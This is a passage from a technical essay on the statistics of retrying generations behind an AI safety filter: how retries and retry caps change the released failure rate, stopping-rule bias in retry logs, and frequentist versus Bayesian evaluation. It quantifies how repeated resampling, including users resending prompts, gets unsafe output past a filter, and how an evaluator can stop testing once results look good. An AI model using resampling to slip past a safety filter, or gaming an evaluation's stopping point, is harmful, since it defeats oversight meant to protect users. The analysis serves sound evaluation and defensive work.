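With 100 solutions per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is very unlikely to be. The rise is more informative than the individual rates. The first group leaves out problems where both of the first two solutions passed, which are probably the easiest, so 28% likely overstates the error rate among early approvals. Two language models judged larger samples and found far fewer errors, but the error rate still rose, from 11.8% to 24.4% for one and from 6.7% to 12.6% for the other.

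Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of passing solutions that are wrong rises with the number of attempts needed. Their proof treats the model's ability on a problem as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Each failure makes low ability more likely, and when ability is low, a larger share of passing solutions is wrong. Under this assumption the share approaches 100%, because some problems are so hard that nearly every passing solution is wrong. In the running example the share levels off at 4.26% only because no prompts are worse than the hard ones.

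### The hundredth completion

Ziegler's colleagues at Redwood Research, the AI safety lab that built the story filter, discussed this effect in 2021 while looking for easy ways to find their classifier's mistakes. One idea was to look at prompts that made the generator especially violent. They reasoned that if the classifier rejects 99 completions and approves the hundredth, the hundredth may be unusually likely to be a mistake. But the system can count its own rejections too, so if the count helps people find mistakes, they could also use it to make the filter stricter after each rejection.

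In the running example, a completion approved after 99 rejections is about 35 times as likely to be unsafe as one approved at the first attempt, but hardly more likely to be unsafe than one approved at the fifth. In real traffic, the risk after 99 rejections is probably higher. A hard prompt in the example has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being followed by 99 rejections in a row, so a real prompt with that many is almost certainly of a kind the example doesn't include.

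Suppose one prompt in a thousand is of a third kind, for which 99.9% of completions are unsafe. The filter approves about 1.1% of these completions, and 92% of those it approves are unsafe. At the first attempt, these prompts add about one unsafe answer per 100,000 prompts, which no ordinary test would detect. By the hundredth attempt, almost all the prompts still without an approved completion are of this kind, so 92% of the completions approved at that attempt are unsafe. With unlimited retries, these prompts raise the released failure rate from 0.45% to 0.54%.

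The proposed remedy can work well. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the filter's miss rate from 1% to 0.2% but makes it reject 40% of safe completions, up from 10%. The operator could use it for every attempt, or only after the first rejection:

| Threshold (two kinds of prompt, no retry cap) | Released failure rate | Average attempts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal throughout | 0.45% | 1.55 |
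| Stricter from the second attempt | 0.21% | 1.85 |
| Stricter throughout | 0.14% | 2.35 |

Tightening only after a rejection gives more than three quarters of the reduction for less than two fifths of the extra attempts. Most ordinary prompts get an answer at the first attempt, so the stricter threshold never applies to them. However, the earlier proof no longer holds even for a single prompt, because the filter now changes between attempts. An evaluator needs separate error rates for each threshold.

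### Retry caps

A retry cap limits how many of these late, risky approvals a system can produce. In the running example, 0.12% of answers are unsafe with a cap of one, 0.23% with a cap of three, 0.40% with a cap of ten, and 0.45% with no cap. These are differences in the system's true failure rate, not errors in estimating it.

The cap affects the failure rate only by changing which prompts get answered. Hard prompts make up 2.3% of answered prompts with a cap of one, 4.9% with a cap of three and 10% with no cap. An answer to a hard prompt is unsafe 4.26% of the time, whatever the cap.

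Batch size affects the failure rate again if the operator caps the number of rounds instead of attempts. With batches of four, one round allows four attempts and gives a rate of 0.27%, while two rounds allow eight attempts and give 0.37%.

An operator could use the scoring of Stroebl and colleagues to choose the cap. In the running example, the first attempt yields 828 safe answers for every unsafe one, the second yields 161 and the third 43. If the operator judges that one unsafe answer does as much harm as 100 safe answers do good, the second attempt is worth making but the third is not, so the best cap is two. An operator who puts the harm at only 20 safe answers has no safety reason to stop, since even late attempts yield about 22 safe answers for each unsafe one.

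A cap on attempts is most useful for hopeless prompts, whose completions are all unsafe. Any approval is then a mistake, and a mistaken approval becomes nearly certain with enough attempts. If the filter misses 1% of unsafe completions, the chance of releasing one is 15% within 16 attempts and 63% within 100. Bae saw this effect in simulations using stored solutions to mathematics and programming problems, where each problem left the queue once the checker accepted an answer. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers and the budget averaged 16 attempts per problem, most of the hopeless problems left the queue with a wrong answer.

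Bae reviewed 221 papers on dividing computation between inputs and found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest inputs the most attempts, with no rule for giving up. In a filtered language model, that policy would allow the most retries on the prompts whose approved completions are most often unsafe.

### Counting the prompts that get no answer

Comparing caps also depends on what the evaluator does with unanswered prompts. The released failure rate leaves them out. Iyengar counts them as failures, while Stroebl and colleagues score them as zero, between a correct answer and a wrong one. For 100,000 prompts in the running example:

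| Retry cap | Unanswered | Unsafe answers | Unsafe, of answered prompts | Unsafe, of all prompts | Unsafe or unanswered, of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,722 | 98 | 0.12% | 0.10% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 5,501 | 218 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1,246 | 393 | 0.40% | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| None | 0 | 446 | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.45% |

More retries make the system look much better if an unanswered prompt counts as a failure, but worse under the other two measures. Counting unanswered prompts as failures makes sense for a program that has to fix a bug. For a safety filter, it obscures how often the system releases harmful output, because a refusal counts the same as a set of dangerous instructions.

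Leaving out unanswered prompts is also a problem, because two systems may then be scored on different prompts. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) compares two ways of training a model that examines images, using the same 200 questions. If unfinished runs count as wrong, the scores are 151 and 139 out of 200, a gap of 6 percentage points. If they are left out, the scores are 151 of 186 and 139 of 178, a gap of 3 points. The paper notes that the 186 and 178 questions are different subsets of the 200.

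For an operator choosing a cap, the most useful figure is the share of additional answers that are unsafe. In the running example, raising the cap from one to three gives 13,221 more answers, of which 120 (0.9%) are unsafe. Removing the cap gives another 5,501, of which 228 (4.1%) are unsafe. The overall unsafe rate rises from 0.12% to 0.23% and then to 0.45%, which makes the second step look only about twice as bad as the first, even though its additional answers are more than four times as likely to be unsafe.

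Users can also undo a cap by resending the same prompt. If everyone who gets no answer keeps resending until one arrives, the rate returns to 0.45% whatever the cap. The system would then log several requests, most of them unanswered, for what was really one prompt with many attempts. To make the cap hold, an operator has to recognise repeated prompts and count their attempts together.

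## Counting the rejected attempts

A system that retries can log every completion it generates, including those the filter rejects. Evaluators can use the log to estimate how often the generator writes something unsafe, with no need to generate more completions. But the stopping rule determines how many completions each prompt contributes, which can distort the estimate even if the filter never makes a mistake.

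Suppose the filter is perfect, so it approves every safe completion and rejects every unsafe one. Suppose also that every prompt has the same raw unsafe rate, p, and that the system makes one attempt at a time until it gets a safe completion. No unsafe text reaches a user, so the released failure rate is zero whatever p is, and only the estimate of p can be wrong.

### Averaging the fraction for each prompt

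An operator might calculate the unsafe fraction of each prompt's completions and average these fractions over all prompts. If p is 50%, the result is 30.7% on average. The table shows why, using the expected counts for 1,600 prompts.

| Attempts needed | Prompts | Completions | Unsafe completions | Unsafe fraction for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 400 | 50% |
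| 3 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 67% |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| 5 or more | 100 | 600 | 500 | 83% on average |
| All | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 30.7% on average |

Half of the 3,200 completions are unsafe, which matches the model's true failure rate. Averaging each prompt's unsafe fraction gives too low a rate because it weights every prompt equally, however many completions the prompt has. Prompts that got a safe completion on the first attempt make up half of the prompts but only a quarter of the completions, so they get too much weight. The unsafe completions are all in the longer runs, which get too little.

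The general formula takes a few steps. A prompt needs n attempts with probability p^(n−1) × (1 − p), and n − 1 of those n completions are unsafe. The unsafe fraction is therefore 1 − 1/n. Averaging 1/n over all possible values of n gives −((1 − p)/p) × ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, so

average unsafe fraction = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × ln(1 − p).

At p = 50% this is 1 + ln 0.5 = 30.7%. At p = 10% it is 1 + 9 × ln 0.9 = 5.2%. For small p the result is close to half the true rate, because nearly every prompt with an unsafe completion has exactly one, followed by a safe one, and so adds 1/2 to the sum instead of 1.

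Collecting more prompts does not correct the bias. With 1,000 prompts and p at 50%, the estimate is still centred on 30.7%, which is 19 points too low, and its standard error of about 1 percentage point would give the operator false confidence in it.

### Families that stop at the first boy

The same arithmetic appears in a well-known puzzle. Every couple in a country has children until they have a boy and then stops. If boys and girls are equally likely at each birth, what fraction of the children are girls? A girl corresponds to an unsafe completion, and a boy to the safe completion that ends the run.

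Landsburg's blog post *A Big Answer* (2010) explains that the expected numbers of boys and girls are equal, but the expected fraction of girls in a single family is 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%. He illustrates the difference with an imaginary block where three families have four girls each and a fourth has twelve boys. The block has 12 girls and 12 boys, but the average fraction of girls per family is 75%.

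For a country of k families, Landsburg gives the expected fraction of girls as roughly 1/2 − 1/(4k), which is never exactly one half. In the comments on a later post, *Slippery Lube* (2010), the physicist Luboš Motl insisted that the answer was 50%, partly because families should count in proportion to their size. Landsburg replied that dividing the expected counts is a different calculation from taking the expectation of the fraction. Motl also pointed out, correctly, that the shortfall of 1/(4k) is tiny compared with the random variation between countries, which is of order 1/√k. For an operator with a long log, this matters more than which of them was right about the expected fraction.

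Gerhold and Hubalek (2025), in *Unparalleled instances of prolifickness, random walks, and square root boundaries*, treat the puzzle rigorously. They list the children of all the families in one sequence, family by family. Each birth is still a fair coin toss, so the fraction of girls among all the children approaches one half as the number of families grows. This holds even if families use different stopping rules, as long as each rule is certain to end eventually. But the average of the fractions within each family depends on the rule. If every family stops as soon as it has one more boy than girls, that average approaches 21%.

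### Dividing the totals

The operator can get the equivalent of the national figure by dividing total unsafe completions by total attempts. Over m prompts, this estimate has a bias of about −p(1 − p)/m. The table gives the estimate's average value when p is 50%.

| Prompts | Average of the fractions | Total unsafe / total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| 10 | 30.7% | 47.5% |
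| 100 | 30.7% | 49.75% |
| 1,000 | 30.7% | 49.98% |

Some bias remains because the number of attempts still depends on the results. If the generator produces more unsafe completions than usual, the system makes more attempts, and the larger denominator limits how much the ratio rises. If it produces fewer, the denominator shrinks, so the ratio falls by more than an equal excess would raise it. With 1,000 prompts, the bias is 0.025 percentage points and the standard error is 1.1 points, so the bias hardly matters.

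An exact correction has existed since 1945. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, considered somebody who counts trials until an event has occurred m times. If this takes n trials, the obvious estimate of the event's frequency is m/n, but Haldane proved that (m − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased. Statisticians call this scheme inverse binomial sampling. In the retry log the event is a safe completion, and m prompts produce exactly m of them. Subtracting Haldane's estimate of the safe rate from 1 gives

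estimate of p = total unsafe completions / (total attempts − 1).

Two prompts are enough to check it. With p at 50%, the possible totals are:

| Total attempts | Probability | Unsafe / attempts | Unsafe / (attempts − 1) | Probability × corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 3/16 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 2/16 |
| 5 | 4/32 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 3/32 |
| 6 | 5/64 | 4/6 | 4/5 | 4/64 |

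The last column continues in the same pattern and sums to exactly 1/2, whereas the uncorrected estimates average 38.6%. Landsburg's readers found the same correction for the family puzzle 65 years after Haldane. *The Extra Half Boy* (Tom M., 2011), a guest post on Landsburg's blog, reports that with at least two families, the expected fraction of girls is exactly one half if the last-born child in the country is left out.

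The correction works because the last completion in the log is always safe and, given the totals, every arrangement of the unsafe completions among the first n − 1 places is equally likely. Given those totals, the chance that the first completion was unsafe is therefore the number of unsafe completions divided by n − 1. The first completion is drawn before any stopping decision, so whether it was unsafe is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of p. Haldane's formula averages this estimate over all possible orders of the log. *An improved estimator of the mean for a sequential binomial sampling plan* (1987) derives an unbiased estimator for a wider family of stopping rules by the same kind of averaging.

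The correction makes little difference in a large log. For 2,000 attempts, it multiplies the estimate by 2,000/1,999. Milanzi, Molenberghs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about trials that either stop at an interim check or double their sample, in *Properties of Estimators in Exponential Family Settings with Observation-based Stopping Rules* (2016). The ordinary average was biased in small samples, but the bias vanished as the samples grew. In large samples, an unbiased alternative had a larger mean squared error than the ordinary average. This result applies to a single growing sample, so it doesn't support averaging the fractions from thousands of separate runs, most of them one or two attempts long.

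### Stopping after a set number of unsafe completions

*A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) explains that a fixed sample size suits some frequencies and not others. Counting 1,000 blood corpuscles gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for a type that makes up 20% of them, which is more precise than many purposes need. For a type that makes up 1%, the standard error is 0.31 points, nearly a third of the frequency itself. Haldane's method, which he did not intend for logs like these, is to count until a set number of the type being measured have turned up. This gives about the same relative precision in both cases.

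A retry log does the reverse, stopping on safe completions, which are usually the common type. To estimate a low unsafe rate precisely, an evaluator should instead run a separate test that continues until it finds a set number, r, of unsafe completions. Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, give guarantees for this design that hold whatever the true rate is. With Haldane's estimator, the root-mean-square relative error is below 1/√(r − 2), so 102 unsafe completions keep it under 10%. If the evaluator only needs to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate with 90% confidence, 17 unsafe completions are enough with a slightly different formula. No estimator based on this kind of stopping can guarantee the same with fewer. At an unsafe rate of 2%, finding 17 takes about 850 completions on average.

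### Full batches

The bias in the average of the fractions is smaller when the system generates completions in batches. Suppose it draws full batches of k and stops after the first batch that contains a safe completion. A whole batch is unsafe with probability p^k, so the number of batches follows the same pattern as the number of single attempts did, with p^k in place of p. All the safe completions are in the final batch, where they make up (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) of the total on average. Multiplying that share by the average of 1 divided by the number of batches gives the safe fraction for a prompt, and hence

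average unsafe fraction = 1 + ((1 − p)/p^k) × ln(1 − p^k).

An operator might also keep only the final batch, since that is where the released output came from. Its average unsafe fraction is (p − p^k)/(1 − p^k). At p = 50%:

| Batch size | Average of the fractions, all batches | Average of the fractions, final batch only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 46.7% |
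| 8 | 49.9% | 49.8% |

Larger batches reduce the bias because the stopping rule has less influence on the sample. With batches of eight, the system stops after the first batch 99.6% of the time, so almost every prompt contributes a fixed sample of eight. How large the batches need to be depends on p. If 80% of completions are unsafe, batches of four still give a measured failure rate of 74.3% when all batches are counted and 66.1% when only the final batch is counted.

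The final batch understates p because the system never stops on a batch that is entirely unsafe. The earlier batches are all entirely unsafe, so deleting them removes their failures from the data. Dividing total unsafe completions by total completions does not correct this, because the deleted completions are missing from both totals. If the operator keeps every batch, dividing the totals works as before, and the remaining bias is only about −(1 − p) × p^k / m.

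### Which way the bias goes

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves general results about the direction of such errors. A multi-armed bandit is an experiment that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs, and a retry loop is a simple case with one option. One of the paper's examples is an experiment that stops at the first success, and its bias formula matches the one above.

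For a single option, they show that

bias of the sample mean = −(covariance of the sample mean and the sample size) / (average sample size).

In the retry log, prompts with more attempts have higher unsafe fractions, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. At p = 50%, the covariance is 0.386 and the average number of attempts is 2. Dividing the first by the second gives the shortfall of 19.3 percentage points.

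Shin and colleagues call a stopping rule optimistic if raising any single observation never makes the experiment run longer. Under an optimistic rule, the sample mean is never too low on average. If a safe completion counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, stopping at the first safe completion, or after the first batch that contains one, is optimistic. The logged safe rate is therefore too high on average, and the logged unsafe rate is too low.

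The bias reverses direction if a red team, a group that deliberately looks for failures, resamples each prompt until the model produces something unsafe. If 2% of completions are unsafe and the team averages each prompt's unsafe fraction, it would get 8.0% on average, four times the true rate. Two teams studying the same generator could therefore report very different rates just because one stops at a success and the other at a failure.

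Averaging the fractions still underestimates p when retries are capped. With a cap of three and p at 50%, the average is 33.3%. Dividing the totals still gives 50% in a large log, provided the log includes the prompts that reached the cap without an answer. If the operator keeps only answered prompts, dividing the totals gives 36.4%, however large the log is, because every run of three unsafe completions is missing.

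### When prompts differ

So far every prompt has had the same unsafe rate. If the rates differ, dividing the totals has a worse problem, because hard prompts generate more attempts and so count more heavily. Suppose the system in the running example had a perfect filter and no retry cap. For every 10,000 prompts, its log would contain:

| | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
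| Prompts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts | 9,184 | 5,000 | 14,184 |
| Unsafe completions | 184 | 4,000 | 4,184 |
| Unsafe share of attempts | 2% | 80% | 29.5% |

The raw unsafe rate over this traffic is 9.8%. The totals overstate it threefold because hard prompts make up 10% of the traffic but 35% of the attempts. In a pool of approved completions with one attempt per prompt, hard prompts were underrepresented, making up only 2.3% of the pool. Haldane's correction removes the small bias caused by stopping but does not change the weighting, so it does not help here.

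With a perfect filter and no cap, this weighting always pushes the estimate upwards, because prompts with higher unsafe rates have longer runs on average. A few extreme prompts can account for much of the log. If one prompt in a thousand had completions that were 99.9% unsafe, it would need 1,000 attempts on average. Adding such prompts to the running example would raise the raw unsafe rate only from 9.8% to 9.9%, but it would raise the unsafe share of the log from 29.5% to 58.6%.

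Human births show a milder version of the effect. *On stopping rules and the sex ratio at birth* (Grech, James and Lauri, 2018) shows that stopping at the first boy leaves the sex ratio unchanged if every couple has the same chance of a boy. Evidence suggests that the chance varies between couples, with a mean of about 51.5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The rule would then lower the share of boys by about half a percentage point, because couples who are less likely to have boys have more children.

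This is another case of informative cluster size, like the animal litters, except that here the hard prompts form the largest groups. *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (2019) explains the usual remedy, which is to weight each member by 1 divided by the size of its group. A related method draws one random member from each group. *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* (2026) traces this method to Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg in 2001.

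Both remedies fail on a retry log. Weighting by inverse size is the same as averaging the fractions for each prompt, and drawing one random attempt from each prompt gives the same answer on average. In the running example that answer is 6.9%, which is too low. Nevalainen, Datta and Oja (2018) explain in *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* that the members of a group must be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution. They warn that this may not hold when the outcomes determine the group's size. It doesn't hold in a retry log, because the last attempt is always safe.

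### Using only the first attempts

The operator can avoid both the stopping bias and the uneven weighting by using only the first attempt for each prompt. The system makes this attempt whatever happens later, and each prompt contributes exactly one. The average is therefore 9.8% for any mixture of prompts. If the system draws batches, the operator can use only the first batch for each prompt. The table compares the methods on a large log from the running example, still with a perfect filter.

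| Method | One attempt at a time | Batches of four |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the fractions | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| Total unsafe / total attempts | 29.5% | 14.4% |
| Final attempt or final batch only | 0% | 8.4% |
| First attempt or first batch only | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The drawback is that the operator throws data away. With one attempt at a time, first attempts make up 71% of the completions in the log but only 980 of the 4,184 unsafe ones. With batches of four, the first batches contain 94% of all completions, so the loss is much smaller.

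How much precision the rejected attempts add depends on whether the prompts share one unsafe rate, p. If they do, dividing total rejections by total attempts gives an estimate with a variance of about p(1 − p)²/m, where m is the number of prompts, compared with p(1 − p)/m for first attempts alone. To get the same precision from first attempts, the operator would need twice as many prompts at p = 50%, but only 2% more at p = 2%.

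If the rates differ and the operator knows nothing else about the prompts, attempts after the first cannot improve an unbiased estimate that scores each prompt by its number of attempts and averages the scores. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, quotes a theorem by Morris DeGroot that gives the formula for an unbiased estimator under inverse binomial sampling. For a run that stops at the first safe completion, the formula gives a score of 0 if the run had one attempt and 1 if it had more, so the estimate depends only on whether the first attempt was unsafe. No other score based on the number of attempts is unbiased for every value of p.

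Extra information or extra sampling can overcome this limit. If the operator can identify the hard prompts, dividing the totals separately for each kind of prompt gives 2% and 80%, and weighting these by their shares of the traffic gives 9.8%. This method uses every attempt, but it works only if the unsafe rate is nearly constant within each kind. An evaluator can also keep generating on each test prompt until there are two safe completions, apply Haldane's formula to each prompt, and average the results. That estimate is unbiased for any mixture of prompts but requires about twice as many attempts. Generating a fixed number of completions for every prompt is simpler and also unbiased.

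Counting only first attempts does not correct for the filter's errors. With the running example's original error rates, the filter rejects 18.7% of first attempts, and 35.6% of all attempts in a log without a retry cap. Neither figure is the raw unsafe rate, because the filter rejects some safe outputs and accepts some unsafe ones. If people labelled random samples without error, they would find 28.7% of all logged attempts unsafe and 9.8% of first attempts unsafe, provided the sample of first attempts included the ones the filter rejected.

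## Whether the stopping rule should affect the conclusion

An evaluator has to know why sampling stopped before using a correction like Haldane's. Statisticians disagree about whether the reason should affect the conclusion. Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs over repeated use, say it must. Most Bayesians, who start with a prior probability for each possible rate and update it with the data, say the reason is irrelevant once the data are known.

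### Three unsafe completions in twelve

Suppose a prompt used to produce unsafe completions half the time, and the developer has retrained the model to lower the rate. An evaluator labels 12 new completions, one at a time, and finds 3 unsafe, including the last. Is this good evidence that the rate is now below one half?

The usual frequentist measure, the p-value, is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rate were still one half. It depends on what other results were possible, and therefore on the evaluator's plan.

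| | Plan A: label 12 completions | Plan B: stop at the third unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| Results at least as extreme | 3 or fewer unsafe in 12 | Third unsafe one comes 12th or later |
| p-value | 299/4,096 = 0.073 | 67/2,048 = 0.033 |
| Unbiased estimate of the rate | 3/12 = 25% | 2/11 = 18% (Haldane's) |
| Probability of this result at rate p | 220 × p³(1 − p)⁹ | 55 × p³(1 − p)⁹ |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the result is significant under plan B but not under plan A, although the 12 completions are the same. The counts come from a coin-tossing example in Lindley and Phillips (1976), *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*.

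The last row, read as a function of p, is called the likelihood. The numbers 220 and 55 count the orders in which the result could occur, with fewer under plan B because the last completion must be unsafe. Neither number depends on p, so neither affects how probable the data are at one rate relative to another. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable at a rate of 25% as at 50%.

### The argument that the rule is irrelevant

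The likelihood principle holds that everything an experiment shows about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood, so two results with proportional likelihoods are equally good evidence for the same conclusions. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) defends this principle at book length, starting from a proof that Allan Birnbaum published in 1962. Many frequentists find both premises of the proof reasonable.

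The first premise is that when chance decides which experiment is run, only the experiment that was run should affect the conclusion. For example, if a coin flip sends a sample to a laboratory in New York instead of one in California, the scientist should interpret the result by the accuracy of the New York laboratory, because the California laboratory did not test the sample. The second premise is that a detail of the data is not evidence about an unknown quantity if the detail has the same probability whatever that quantity is.

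Suppose a coin flip chooses between plans A and B, and the result is 3 unsafe in 12. The probability that the coin chose plan A is then 220/275, or 80%, whatever p is. The second premise therefore implies that learning which plan the coin chose adds no evidence about p. The first premise implies that the evidence is the same as if the evaluator had used that plan without a coin. So 3 unsafe in 12 is the same evidence about p under both plans.

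A frequentist can accept the coin-flip premise and still reject the conclusion. On this view, if the coin flip selects plan B, the relevant error rates are plan B's, and merging its results with plan A's discards the information needed to calculate them. Berger and Wolpert concede that the likelihood principle conflicts with the requirement that stated confidence hold up in repeated use. They prefer the likelihood principle because nobody has derived the other requirement from equally simple premises.

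They also argue that adjusting the estimate to the plan makes it less accurate. Suppose a coin again picks the plan, and the labels arrive in a particular order that ends with the third unsafe one. Both plans give that order the same probability. An evaluator who reports 25% under plan A and 18% under plan B will have a larger average squared error, at every true rate, than one who reports the midpoint of 21.6% under both. This doesn't settle whether squared error is the right standard, and an evaluator who insists on an unbiased estimate for each plan may accept the larger error.

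The Bayesian calculation multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The factor of 220 or 55 cancels in the rescaling, so *The likelihood principle*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gets the same Bayesian answer for both designs. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rate is below one half is 95.4%, and the average of the updated distribution is 28.6%.

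The Bayesian conclusion depends a good deal on the prior. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is an even chance that the retraining did nothing, and otherwise considers all rates below one half equally likely. Given the data, the probability that the rate is still exactly one half is 27%. A Bayesian evaluator therefore has to justify the choice of prior, much as a frequentist has to justify the stopping plan.

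Berger and Wolpert find it absurd that a result's significance can depend on what the experimenter planned but never did. In their example, the mean of a scientist's 100 observations is two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level if the scientist always planned to stop at 100. If the scientist would have collected another 100 after a nonsignificant result, the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors and the same data are no longer significant.

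### Sampling until the result looks right

The frequentist has a good reason for asking about those plans. Suppose the retraining did nothing and the rate is still one half. An evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after every batch of labels and stops at the first significant result. With large batches of equal size, the chance of a false finding is:

| Number of checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
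|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false finding | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

If there is no limit on the number of checks, a false finding is certain to occur eventually. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, raised this problem in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He granted that posterior probabilities, which a Bayesian holds after seeing the data, do not depend on the stopping rule, and he saw this as a weakness of Bayesian methods.

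Bayesian intervals are open to the same manipulation. With normally distributed data and a flat prior, the 95% Bayesian interval matches the ordinary confidence interval, so an experimenter can keep sampling until it excludes zero. The blog post *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) points out that this interval is certain to be wrong if the true value is zero.

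Berger and Wolpert reply that a flat prior treats zero as no more plausible than any other value. Someone who suspects that zero may be exactly right should give it some prior probability, which changes the conclusion sharply. For example, suppose the evaluator samples until the unsafe share is 1.96 standard errors from one half. This takes 10,000 completions, of which 5,098 are unsafe, and the p-value is 0.05. A Bayesian who gave a 50% prior probability to a rate of exactly one half, and spread the rest evenly over all rates, would now put the probability of one half at 92%. Reaching 1.96 standard errors only after 10,000 completions is evidence for one half, because most other rates would have produced a much larger gap by then.

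This answer works well if the Bayesian has thought of the right special value. Berger and Wolpert note that Bayesian statements of accuracy are correct in the long run if the prior is correct. If the true rates of the systems under test were distributed as the prior assumes, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate under any stopping rule that used only the data. A frequentist wants that coverage guarantee for each possible true rate separately, including the one an interested party hopes to reject. This demand seems reasonable for a safety evaluation, since the developer may control when testing stops and readers may not agree on a prior.

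Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, recalled that when he first heard the idea that stopping rules are irrelevant to the conclusion, he thought it "so patently wrong". Ten years later, he could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

### Two stopping rules in one evaluation

A filtered model has a rule for when to stop generating outputs for a prompt, and its evaluator has a rule for when to stop collecting labels. The generation rule is part of the system, so it can change the failure rate of released outputs as well as the log. The evaluator's rule can affect only the estimate of that rate, for example when the evaluator checks the labels every hour and stops once they look good.

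The stopping rule or the selection rule can depend on results when the other does not. For example, only the selection rule depends on results if an evaluator labels the log for exactly 1,000 prompts from a system that retries until an output is approved. Only the stopping rule does if the system makes one attempt per prompt and the evaluator labels outputs until the third unsafe one appears.

The likelihood argument can be applied to a complete retry log from a system with a perfect filter, assuming that all prompts share one unsafe rate, p. Whatever made the system stop, the probability of the whole log is p raised to the number of unsafe completions, times (1 − p) raised to the number of safe ones. This probability is highest when p equals total unsafe completions divided by total attempts, so the argument does not support averaging each prompt's unsafe fraction. An analyst can ignore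 the stopping rule only when using the full likelihood.

### What the record must contain

Berger and Wolpert limit the principle to rules that depend on the unknown rate only through the recorded data. In one of their examples, the probability of success is either 0.49, with observations arriving about once a second, or 0.51, with observations arriving about once an hour. The experimenter stops at the first observation after one minute. If there are 60 observations, the time they took is almost enough by itself to show that the probability is 0.49, so the analysis must include the arrival times. An evaluator who stops labelling because a colleague's separate test found failures is in a similar position if the record omits the colleague's results.

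Milanzi and colleagues, using the terms of missing-data theory, state that a Bayesian or likelihood analysis can ignore the stopping rule if stopping depends only on observed outcomes and the rule's parameters carry no information about the failure rate. These conditions are not always enough for a frequentist analysis.

Discarding the rejected completions breaks this condition. The stopping rule is harmless in a full log, but it now also determines which data are kept. Suppose a system with a perfect filter and no retry cap answers nine prompts, and the operator keeps only the nine released outputs. All nine would be safe at any p below 100%, so the likelihood is 1 across that range and the outputs contain no information about p within it. An analyst who treated them as nine ordinary draws would instead use a likelihood of (1 − p)⁹ and, with a flat prior, would be 95% sure that p is below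 26%.

Recording only the best-scoring completion in each batch has a similar effect. If the scores rank every safe completion ahead of every unsafe one, the best completion in a batch of four is unsafe only if all four are. When each completion is unsafe with probability p, the recorded one is unsafe with probability p⁴. If p is 50%, an analyst who ignores the selection will report a failure rate of 6.25%. Someone who knows the selection rule and trusts the ranking can recover p by using p⁴ in the likelihood.

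A complete log can also mislead if the analyst treats different prompts as alike, which is how the running example's raw unsafe rate of 9.8% came out as 29.5%. The likelihood for each prompt is still free of the stopping rule, but the prompts do not share one p. A better model lets the rate vary. With two kinds of prompt and a perfect filter, the probability that a run takes n attempts is

0.90 × 0.02ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.80ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.20,

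and the analyst would estimate the shares and the two rates from the run lengths. In a large log this recovers 9.8%, provided that there really are only two kinds.

### Intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops

A frequentist who wants to stop freely can use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each label. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated evaluations if the evaluator fixes the sample size beforehand. For a 95% confidence sequence C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, the requirement is stricter:

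probability that Cₙ contains the true rate for every n ≥ 1 is at least 95%.

If all the intervals are correct at once, the interval at which the evaluator stops is correct too, whatever the reason for stopping.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It divides the permitted error probability, α, among all possible sample sizes and allots 6α/(π²n²) to size n. These shares add up to α. Applying a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality at each size gives the interval

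observed rate ± √( ln(π²n² / 3α) / 2n ).

This method is easy to calculate but gives wide intervals. A method with narrower intervals gives each candidate rate r a score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if r is the true rate, does not rise on average from one label to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true rate's score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *CELEUS* (2026) builds its intervals from scores of this kind, keeping the candidates whose scores stay below 1/α, which is 20 for 95% confidence.

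For k unsafe completions out of n, one valid score is the probability of the data averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, divided by their probability at r:

score(r) = k! (n − k)! / ( (n + 1)! × rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

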